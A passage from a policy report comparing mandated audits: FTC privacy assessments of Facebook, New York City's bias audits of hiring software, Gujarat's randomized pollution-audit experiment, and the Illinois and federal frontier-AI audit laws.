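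The redactions also made it hard for outside experts to judge PwC's work. The firm's financial audits, by contrast, are inspected by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which in 2011 reported serious problems in more than a third of those it had examined, including too much reliance on what managers told the auditors. According to Gray, the accountants' professional body did not appear to police privacy attestations.

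Ireland's data protection commissioner reviewed Facebook directly in 2011 and 2012. According to Gray, the commissioner required 45 specific changes, and Facebook credited the review with giving its privacy work "a substantial boost". The review produced a list of changes that someone could check, though it did not prevent the Cambridge Analytica affair either. The FTC has a small budget for this kind of work. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the United States had been trying to oversee privacy "on the cheap".

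### What changed in 2019

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty and a new order, without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists three alleged violations of the first order. Two concerned misleading statements to users. The third was that Facebook had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy program, although PwC had certified that the program's controls were effective. The FTC (2019) also alleged that Facebook had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules.

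The *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia approved in April 2020, sets out the new terms, which address many of the weaknesses Gray had described. The assessor must now look for gaps in the program, cite specific evidence for each finding and explain why that evidence is sufficient. No finding may rest primarily on managers' assertions. Facebook must tell the assessor all material facts and send every report to the FTC. If the agency asks for the assessor's files, the assessor must hand them over within ten days and can't withhold any as confidential.

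Facebook still chooses the assessor. The FTC could already reject its choice under the 2012 order, so the main change here is that the Justice Department can reject it too.

The order also specifies much more of the privacy program, so Facebook has less freedom to decide what an assessor will test. App developers must certify every year that they follow Facebook's rules, and Facebook must monitor whether they do. Before launching a product that poses a material privacy risk, the company must record any known safeguards it decided not to use and why. If it confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must tell the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. This rule would have required Facebook to report the Cambridge Analytica affair soon after confirming it.

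A new privacy committee of independent directors must approve the hiring or removal of the assessor. It meets the assessor at least once a quarter, partly without managers present. This gives an assessor who disagrees with management someone else in the company to talk to.

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must personally certify each quarter that the company has the required privacy program, and each year that it is complying with the whole order. The FTC (2019) warned that a false certification could bring him civil or criminal penalties. However, he may rely on his own knowledge, certifications from staff and summaries of internal reports, so he could sign in good faith without knowing about a serious problem that nobody had reported.

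### What the new assessor found

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order, covering six months. It considered the privacy program's framework "appropriately comprehensive" but found "substantial" shortfalls, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. The explanation of these shortfalls is redacted in the public version of the 230-page report.

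Protiviti was much more critical than PwC had been. The new instructions probably contributed, since the 2012 order required the assessor to certify the controls and the new order required it to look for gaps. But Facebook also had a different assessor and a new program that had to meet stricter requirements, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

It is harder to tell whether the assessment changed what Facebook did. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021), the company's chief privacy officer, wrote that the agreement had improved "virtually every aspect" of its approach to privacy, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. The order also required many of the changes, such as the board committee, so they would have happened whatever Protiviti found. The redactions keep outsiders from checking whether Facebook fixed the gaps.

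In May 2023 the FTC used Protiviti's findings against the company, by then renamed Meta. It alleged that the number and seriousness of the gaps posed "substantial risks to the public", as quoted in WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023). According to the law firm ZwillGen, the FTC also alleged that coding errors in the Messenger Kids app had let children communicate with people their parents had not approved.

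The agency proposed to bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. Meta would also have to stop releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. Few mandated reviews give an outside reviewer the power to delay a project. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), a critique by lawyers, objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". That power would also have given Meta a much stronger reason to choose a lenient assessor.

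Meta called the action a "political stunt" and promised to "vigorously fight" it, JD Supra (2023) reported. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, objected that the FTC was relying on a 2021 report, the first in a series, when another was probably due that summer. The objection is reasonable because a program in its first six months is likely to have gaps. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, took the same findings as evidence that the 2020 order had been ineffective. But the order required the assessor to look for gaps, and a clean report would not have proved that the program worked, just as PwC's had not.

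In January 2025 the FTC issued a decision on its authority to modify the order, according to the FTC's docket, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025). Meta was still contesting that authority in November 2026, three and a half years after the FTC acted on the assessor's findings. Its lawyer told a federal judge that month that only the judge's court had jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

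State governments got commitments from Meta through a lawsuit instead. In August 2026, days into the trial, the company agreed to pay $17 billion and to limit users under 18 to two hours a day on its apps (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*). The case mainly concerned addictive design, which the privacy assessments were not meant to examine, but the states also claimed that Meta had unlawfully collected data from children under 13.

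## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software. Since July 2023, employers that screen applicants with certain tools have had to publish audit results on their own websites, whereas Facebook's privacy assessments reached the public with many pages blacked out. Researchers who looked for the employers' audits found very few.

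### What an employer has to do

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) prohibits employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results before using the tool and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

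The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, ranking or recommendation. The law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human recruiters. An employer that weighs the score the same as an applicant's work experience doesn't need an audit.

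The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, the department does not approve auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool and share it with customers, but only the employers are responsible for making sure an audit is done. The city has little power over software companies based elsewhere, although those companies usually hold the data an auditor needs.

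### The impact ratio

If a tool recommends 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants for an interview, the selection rates are 50 percent and 30 percent. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 30/50, or 0.6.

US agencies that enforce employment law have long used a "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may disadvantage a group. The tool in this example would have to recommend 40 Black applicants to reach 0.8. This is a rule of thumb, so an employer with a lower ratio may be able to justify its method, and one with a higher ratio can still be breaking the law.

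The auditor must calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The required audit does not cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

If a tool gives each applicant a score, the auditor compares how often members of each group score above the median. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in each group score above the median. The published audit would show a ratio of 1.0 for both groups. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 come from one group and 4 from the other, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is 0.25.

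### Employers that published nothing

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024).

The 373 employers that published no audit didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have used it without giving the score enough weight to need an audit. A few may have posted an audit that the students didn't find. Others may have done the audit and withheld a bad result, which would be a violation. A job seeker looking at the website can't tell these employers apart. Researchers can count the employers that have visibly complied but not those that have failed to comply, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

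The law's definition of a covered tool depends on how an employer uses it, so two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether the law applies, and there is no formal way to challenge that decision. To check it, an official would have to find out how recruiters actually weigh the tool's score.

*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023. It concludes that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Sixteen interviews can't establish how many companies reasoned this way, but the small number of published audits is consistent with the conclusion. Illinois's audit law and the federal FRONTIER bill rely more on numerical thresholds, which leave a company less room to decide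 that the law doesn't apply to it.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 may give rejected applicants evidence for such a lawsuit. Companies that reported weak financial controls under Sarbanes-Oxley faced a similar problem when they later had to correct their accounts.

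Avoiding the audit differs from ritual compliance, in which the organization carries out the review. A better auditor or a stricter test would not affect an employer that has decided the law does not apply to it.

### What the published audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits by 11 auditors.

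In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that 96 percent of ratios were above 0.8, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios. The earlier study had 386 ratios from 13 distinct reports, so the low ones, about 15 in all, could have put one in every report. Both figures leave out employers that kept their results private, and Wright and colleagues suspect that this makes the published ratios look better.

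Many applicants' race or sex was also unknown. The rules require auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason, but prohibit them from guessing which groups those people belonged to. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of audits were missing this data for at least some applicants, and in several audits applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

Missing race data can change the ratio substantially. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.8. Another 25 applicants did not give their race. If all 25 belonged to the second group and the tool rejected them all, that group's selection rate would be 32 percent (40/125) and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If the tool had selected all 25 instead, the rate would be 52 percent (65/125) and the ratio would rise to 1.04.

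Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of applicants with missing data. In the worst case, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely because it assumes that all of these applicants belonged to the group in question. When the researchers assumed instead that they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28 percent. A published ratio just above 0.8 is therefore weak reassurance, though neither figure is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

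Some audits had little connection to the employer's own hiring. The rules let auditors use invented test data if there are too few real applicants, and 16 percent of the reports did. In one of them, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which would produce similar results for every group no matter how biased the real tool was. The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. Readers often can't tell how much of the pooled data came from the employer that posted the audit.

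Other defects were easy to see. In 86 percent of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. More than half of the audits included an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require.

### No duty to act on a bad result

An employer can do a flawless audit, find a ratio of 0.3, publish it and keep using the tool. DCWP tells employers that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results".

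The department's rules contain an example of this. An imaginary employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Among the 12 Asian women, 25 percent score above the median, compared with 75 percent of Hispanic men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.33. Only three of the women score above the median, so the ratio could easily be due to chance, but the rules don't require the employer to check.

The city relied on publicity to improve the tools, reasoning that job seekers could avoid employers with biased software and that employers and vendors would want better results to protect their reputations. Groves and colleagues think this reasoning was faulty. Someone who needs a job may not be able to turn down an employer over its impact ratios, even if they are easy to find. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

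Any real pressure therefore has to come from other laws, such as the federal, state and city bans on discrimination in hiring. But the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) would not normally see a tool's results unless somebody complained, and the city's audit law does not require employers to send the agency their audits. Federal protection may also be weakening. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, wrote that the Trump administration was attacking the legal rule against practices that disadvantage a group without good reason, even unintentionally.

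### Waiting for complaints

The city mostly enforced the law by waiting for job seekers to complain. In its guide, the city asks them to give the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know either.

The department had not sought this job. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for this. She described an "education-first approach" and said the number of complaints had not been significant.

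In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The reviewers called 311, the city's hotline, to complain about hiring tools. The hotline misrouted 75 percent of the calls, so they never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

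The reviewers also rechecked the department's work on 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found one problem, while the reviewers found at least 17 potential ones, including doubts about auditors' independence and the data they used. Department staff had neither followed their own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from outside researchers' lists of published audits, so even this check did not cover employers that had published nothing.

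Timko and Schmidt describe the department's response in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised better handling of complaints, closer review of audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't depend on complaints.

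The department also told the reviewers that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it relied on complaints and published audits, which were unlikely to reveal it. The Comptroller concluded that the department could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave it no such power.

### What the law did produce

The law did create a market for auditors and a body of public data. Eleven firms had published audits within about sixteen months, and Gerchick and colleagues compiled the results into a public dataset. The defects in the audits are well known partly because the city made employers publish the audits. The Comptroller could also use the researchers' lists to check the department's work.

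A future law could easily fix some of the defects. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would post them all in one place. They also recommend a standard format and a rule against overwriting old audits, because several employers had replaced the previous year's results at the same web address.

The audits may also have changed some tools before anyone published a result. A vendor that expects an audit has a reason to test its software and fix a low ratio first, and an employer may quietly drop a tool that does badly. Nobody has measured how often either happens. Comparing audits from successive years doesn't help much, because auditors changed which data they used and often did not identify the version of the tool. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law had reduced or increased discrimination.

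### A new commissioner

Enforcement may become stricter under Sam Levine, who took over the department in 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money, staff and technical expertise, and algorithmic decisions are one of Levine's early priorities. The firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

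In May, City Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside the department to take complaints about the use of AI in hiring and other areas (Hoodline (2026)). New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect city employees but does not change the audit requirement.

More staff could fix the weakest part of enforcement without changing the law. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If Levine uses them to find out how employers weigh their tools' scores, the city could begin to tell which employers without a published audit are exempt and which are breaking the law. But the city still could not make an employer stop using a tool because of a bad impact ratio unless the employer was also violating a discrimination law.

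## Pollution audits in Gujarat, a randomized experiment

In 2009, economists working with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, randomly selected half of a group of factories that were required to have pollution audits. These factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the two halves over the next two years.

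Researchers studying impact statements had no such comparison group, and those studying Sarbanes-Oxley had to compare companies on either side of a size cutoff. The Gujarat experiment formed its two groups at random, so it is the strongest evidence in this report that the design of a mandated audit can decide whether it becomes a ritual. Because it compares two kinds of audit, it can't show what the factories would have done without one.

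### Auditors hired by the plants

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections didn't seem to be enforcing the pollution limits. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year to measure the pollutants in their wastewater and chimney gases. The auditor then sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

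The safeguards were strict on paper. The board had to recertify each audit team every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor could lose certification for filing an inaccurate report, and a plant could lose its water and electricity if it didn't file a report.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as listed companies in the United States do with their accountants. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed their payments reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A real audit of a textile plant, with all the sampling and laboratory tests, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

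The board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the board's review of them was mostly a formality. An association of dye manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the scheme, partly because the board was not following up on the reports. The court refused in 2010 and told the board to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives of its office", according to CAIN India.

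### Readings just below the limit

To find out how much the plants were really emitting, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements. The engineers arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and sampled at the same places.

The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit and that 73 percent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

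The engineers' readings were widely spread, so the bunching in the auditors' readings just below the limit did not reflect the plants' actual emissions. If plants had saved money by cleaning their emissions just enough to pass, or if a friendly regulator had set the limit where most plants already were, the engineers' readings would have bunched too. Some of the engineers' readings were far below the limit, so the auditors had made a few clean plants look dirtier than they were. An auditor who has measured nothing still has to report a number, and one slightly below the limit pleases the client without attracting attention.

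Scheduling audits in advance can't explain most of the gap. A plant could have run its filters on the day of the audit and switched them off before the engineers came, but auditors also scheduled their visits under the new arrangement, where the gap nearly disappeared.

Across all the pollutants, the plants' own auditors reported about 85 percent of readings as within the limit. The engineers found that only 56 percent were.

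### A different way to hire an auditor

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The lottery assigned 233 to the new arrangement for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the other 240 stayed under the existing one.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants, and the plants could not switch auditors. They paid the auditors from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and a modest profit. Engineers re-checked a random 20 percent of the readings, and the auditors knew this could happen but not when. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

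False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. The gap between what auditors reported and what engineers found shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some auditors still misreported their readings. For particles, auditors placed 39 percent of plants just below the limit, while engineers found 14 percent in that range.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements, they found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit if the plant had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

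About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. Nearly all of the reduction came from cleaner wastewater, with no clear change in air pollution. Yet the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

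Pollution could fall without more plants meeting the limit because many were so far above it. One common measure of wastewater pollution is how much oxygen the wastewater would use up in a river. The limit on this measure was 30 milligrams per liter, but the engineers' readings averaged 191 at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere. A plant that cut its reading from 400 to 200 would have polluted the river much less but still exceeded the legal limit.

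The improvement was concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which were also the most likely to be punished if an audit reported their pollution accurately. When the board's own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases, compared with more than 70 percent for readings over ten times the limit.

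The evidence on emissions is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. However, they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Roughly 30 percent of the plants also filed no audit in a given year, and the new arrangement did not change that share. Among the plants that filed, the effect on emissions was smaller and not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the dirtiest plants in the comparison group had skipped the audits, much as an employer in New York with a bad impact ratio might publish nothing. Their main estimate avoids this problem by including plants that filed no audit.

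They estimated the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of the cleaner air and water at $7,300, but called these numbers "far from definitive".

### Four changes at once

Each plant under the new arrangement got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Testing the parts separately would have meant dividing the 473 plants into groups too small to give useful estimates.

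The parts probably also depend on one another. If plants had still chosen their own auditors, auditors known to be lenient would have won more business, even with occasional re-checks. Raising the fee without re-checks would have let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. If auditors had been assigned at random but paid 15,000 rupees, the fee would not have covered the cost of the samples.

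Reported pollution at the plants under the new arrangement fell during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not assign it randomly, so something else may have changed at the same time.

In the comparison group, auditors had no reason to expect re-checks until the researchers carried some out near the end of the study. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked then reported more accurately on plants that had hired them. The threat of a re-check may therefore make reports more accurate even when the plant chooses the auditor, though the researchers consider this evidence tentative.

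A legislature that adopts only one part of the package can't count on the same result. This also applies to legislators drafting AI audit bills, who have to decide who pays the auditor too.

### Twice as many inspections

The same economists ran a second experiment at the same time, on inspections by the board's own staff. It covered 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit experiment. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how they doubled the inspection rate for half the plants and chose at random where the extra inspections would go.

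These plants were twice as likely to be cited for a violation but no more likely to be penalized, according to the summary of the economists' *Replication Data for: The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Compliance rose only slightly, and average pollution hardly changed. The researchers also sent some plants a letter reminding them of the limits, but the letter had no significant effect.

The board's files show that it was willing to punish plants. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) traces one plant's dealings with the board. Inspectors visited in September 2008, and in January the board ordered the plant to close. The plant installed pollution-control equipment about two weeks later. Inspectors came back twice and were apparently not satisfied, because in May the board ordered the plant to close again. The plant then changed its production process, and the board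 lifted the order in June.

The officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspections the experiment had added, and they responded to similar findings in similar ways. But the added inspections turned up fewer extreme violators than those the board chose, and the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violators. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. That estimate comes from a model of how the board and the plants behave, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

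Regulators often took no further action after citing a plant that was moderately over the limit, so the plant had little reason to buy new equipment. An official who judged the program by its citations would still have considered it a success.

The two experiments each raised legal compliance by about the same amount, 2 or 3 percentage points, but they had different effects on average pollution. One possible reason is that accurate audits may have exposed extreme polluters that the board would otherwise have missed. A real audit measured a plant's emissions three times a year, while the board had taken a pollution reading at only about 40 percent of the plants in the year before the study. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

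The results also suggest that random selection is useful for assigning auditors, because it prevents a plant from shopping for a lenient one. It is less useful for choosing which plants to inspect, where the regulator can use what it already knows about which ones pollute heavily.

### Why Gujarat was a favorable case

The amount of pollution in a sample is a physical quantity, and two engineers using the same standard method should get similar results. The law set a limit for each pollutant, so nobody had to argue about what counted as a bad reading. The travel, sampling and laboratory work that auditors had often skipped would also have been cheap, at about 26,000 rupees (roughly $520) per plant. The engineering colleges that did the re-checks were not allowed to audit these plants, so they were not competing for the plants' business.

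The board could also punish a plant severely for a bad result. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once.

Few of the other reviews had all of these advantages. In New York, someone can recalculate an impact ratio, but the audit law sets no limit for it and no penalty for a bad one. The FTC could punish Facebook, but nobody could take a second sample to check whether the company's privacy program was adequate.

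The researchers observed the new arrangement for only two years. They warned that the engineers doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. They also thought other fields might need a different arrangement. A financial auditor, for example, needs time to learn a client's books, so it may be better to assign one for several years.

### What Gujarat and India kept

Gujarat adopted part of the package. In 2015 the board issued guidelines requiring random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to. EPIC India, a University of Chicago energy research group unrelated to the privacy organization EPIC, reported that the guidelines also required the auditors' work to be double-checked.

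Random assignment lasted until at least 2020, when the board was allotting auditors "through randomization", according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020). But this does not show that the readings are still accurate. Checking that would take another round of unannounced measurements.

The state of Odisha also assigns auditors at random, but relies more on their reports. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) exempted medium-risk plants from routine inspections, previously done every two or three years, if they submitted an audit every year. The board therefore has fewer chances to notice a false report.

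India introduced national Environment Audit Rules in August 2025 (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). They create a class of registered auditors to supplement government inspections. Rule 13 requires random assignment of auditors to projects, but another rule lists audits that auditors undertake "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company behind the project. The rules don't explain how a company can assign an audit if the auditor is chosen at random. Under the rules, auditors have authority to enter a site and take samples only when a government body has assigned the work.

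The rules also leave the fee and payment method to later guidelines, so they do not settle whether auditors will depend on the companies for their income. An agency will monitor auditors' performance, and the government can ban auditors who falsify data, but the rules do not require random re-checks. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

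## Illinois's audit law and the federal FRONTIER bill

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require a similar audit nationwide. It would also require the very largest developers to hire a licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

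Both measures build on the frontier AI framework, the published document in which a developer explains how it identifies catastrophic risks and decides whether to deploy a model. The developer writes the framework and can change it, so an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed it may approve a bad framework, much as PwC approved a privacy program that Facebook had designed.

### Which developers Illinois covers

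The Illinois legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). At the signing, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

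The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. It requires a framework and an audit only from "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that spends billions on training but has little revenue would not need an audit, however capable its models are.

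The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

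The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, when large developers must start filing a disclosure statement with the state. The duties to follow a published framework and hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same dates. A developer that becomes large later has 90 days to hire an auditor. The law sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until well into 2028 or later.

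### What the auditor checks

The auditor examines whether the developer complied with all of Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, but it also includes requirements the developer cannot rewrite. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets its risk thresholds and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification. It must also publish a report with each new model, regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of risk from internal use, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

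These are mostly duties to document, publish and be truthful. The framework must describe how the developer approaches its thresholds and safeguards, but the Act doesn't set a threshold or require the safeguards to be sufficient. A developer could tolerate a high chance that its model would help someone build a weapon and still comply, as long as it described its approach honestly and followed it. The Illinois audit checks more than whether the developer followed its own rules, but it is still a compliance audit.

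The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and recommend ways to improve compliance. The most promising part of the report is a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority.

Suppose a framework requires the head of safety to approve every deployment. The auditor finds six signed approvals for six deployments, so the company has followed its rule. But the records show that the head of safety signed each one within an hour of receiving a 200-page test report. As with the controller's signatures under Sarbanes-Oxley, a careful auditor could conclude that this control isn't working.

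The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditors of financial controls have a detailed standard and a board that inspects their files. Illinois created no similar body to decide what a frontier audit should involve or check whether auditors did the work.

### Who chooses the auditor and who reads the report

An auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results.

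These rules prohibit the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor may still go easy on a client in the hope of being rehired. Gujarat's old scheme required both certification and rotation of auditors, but their reports were still unreliable. Illinois requires neither, nor does it require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditors' work.

The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, without redactions. To protect trade secrets and security, it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions are reasonable because a detailed account of a model's safeguards would help anyone trying to defeat them. But if the auditor keeps few notes, other people will have little evidence to check the audit against.

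Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the developer can still redact the report if they ask for access to it. The law exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. But no clause requires the developer to give them one, so the auditor and the developer may be the only people who ever read the whole report.

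A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited false statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit covers, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. The law sets no penalty for rejecting an auditor's recommendation, though a company could be fined for continuing to break its framework after a warning.

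### Two reviews in the federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with four cosponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the bill replaced the Great American AI Act, a broader draft from June that also included independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that would assess developers.

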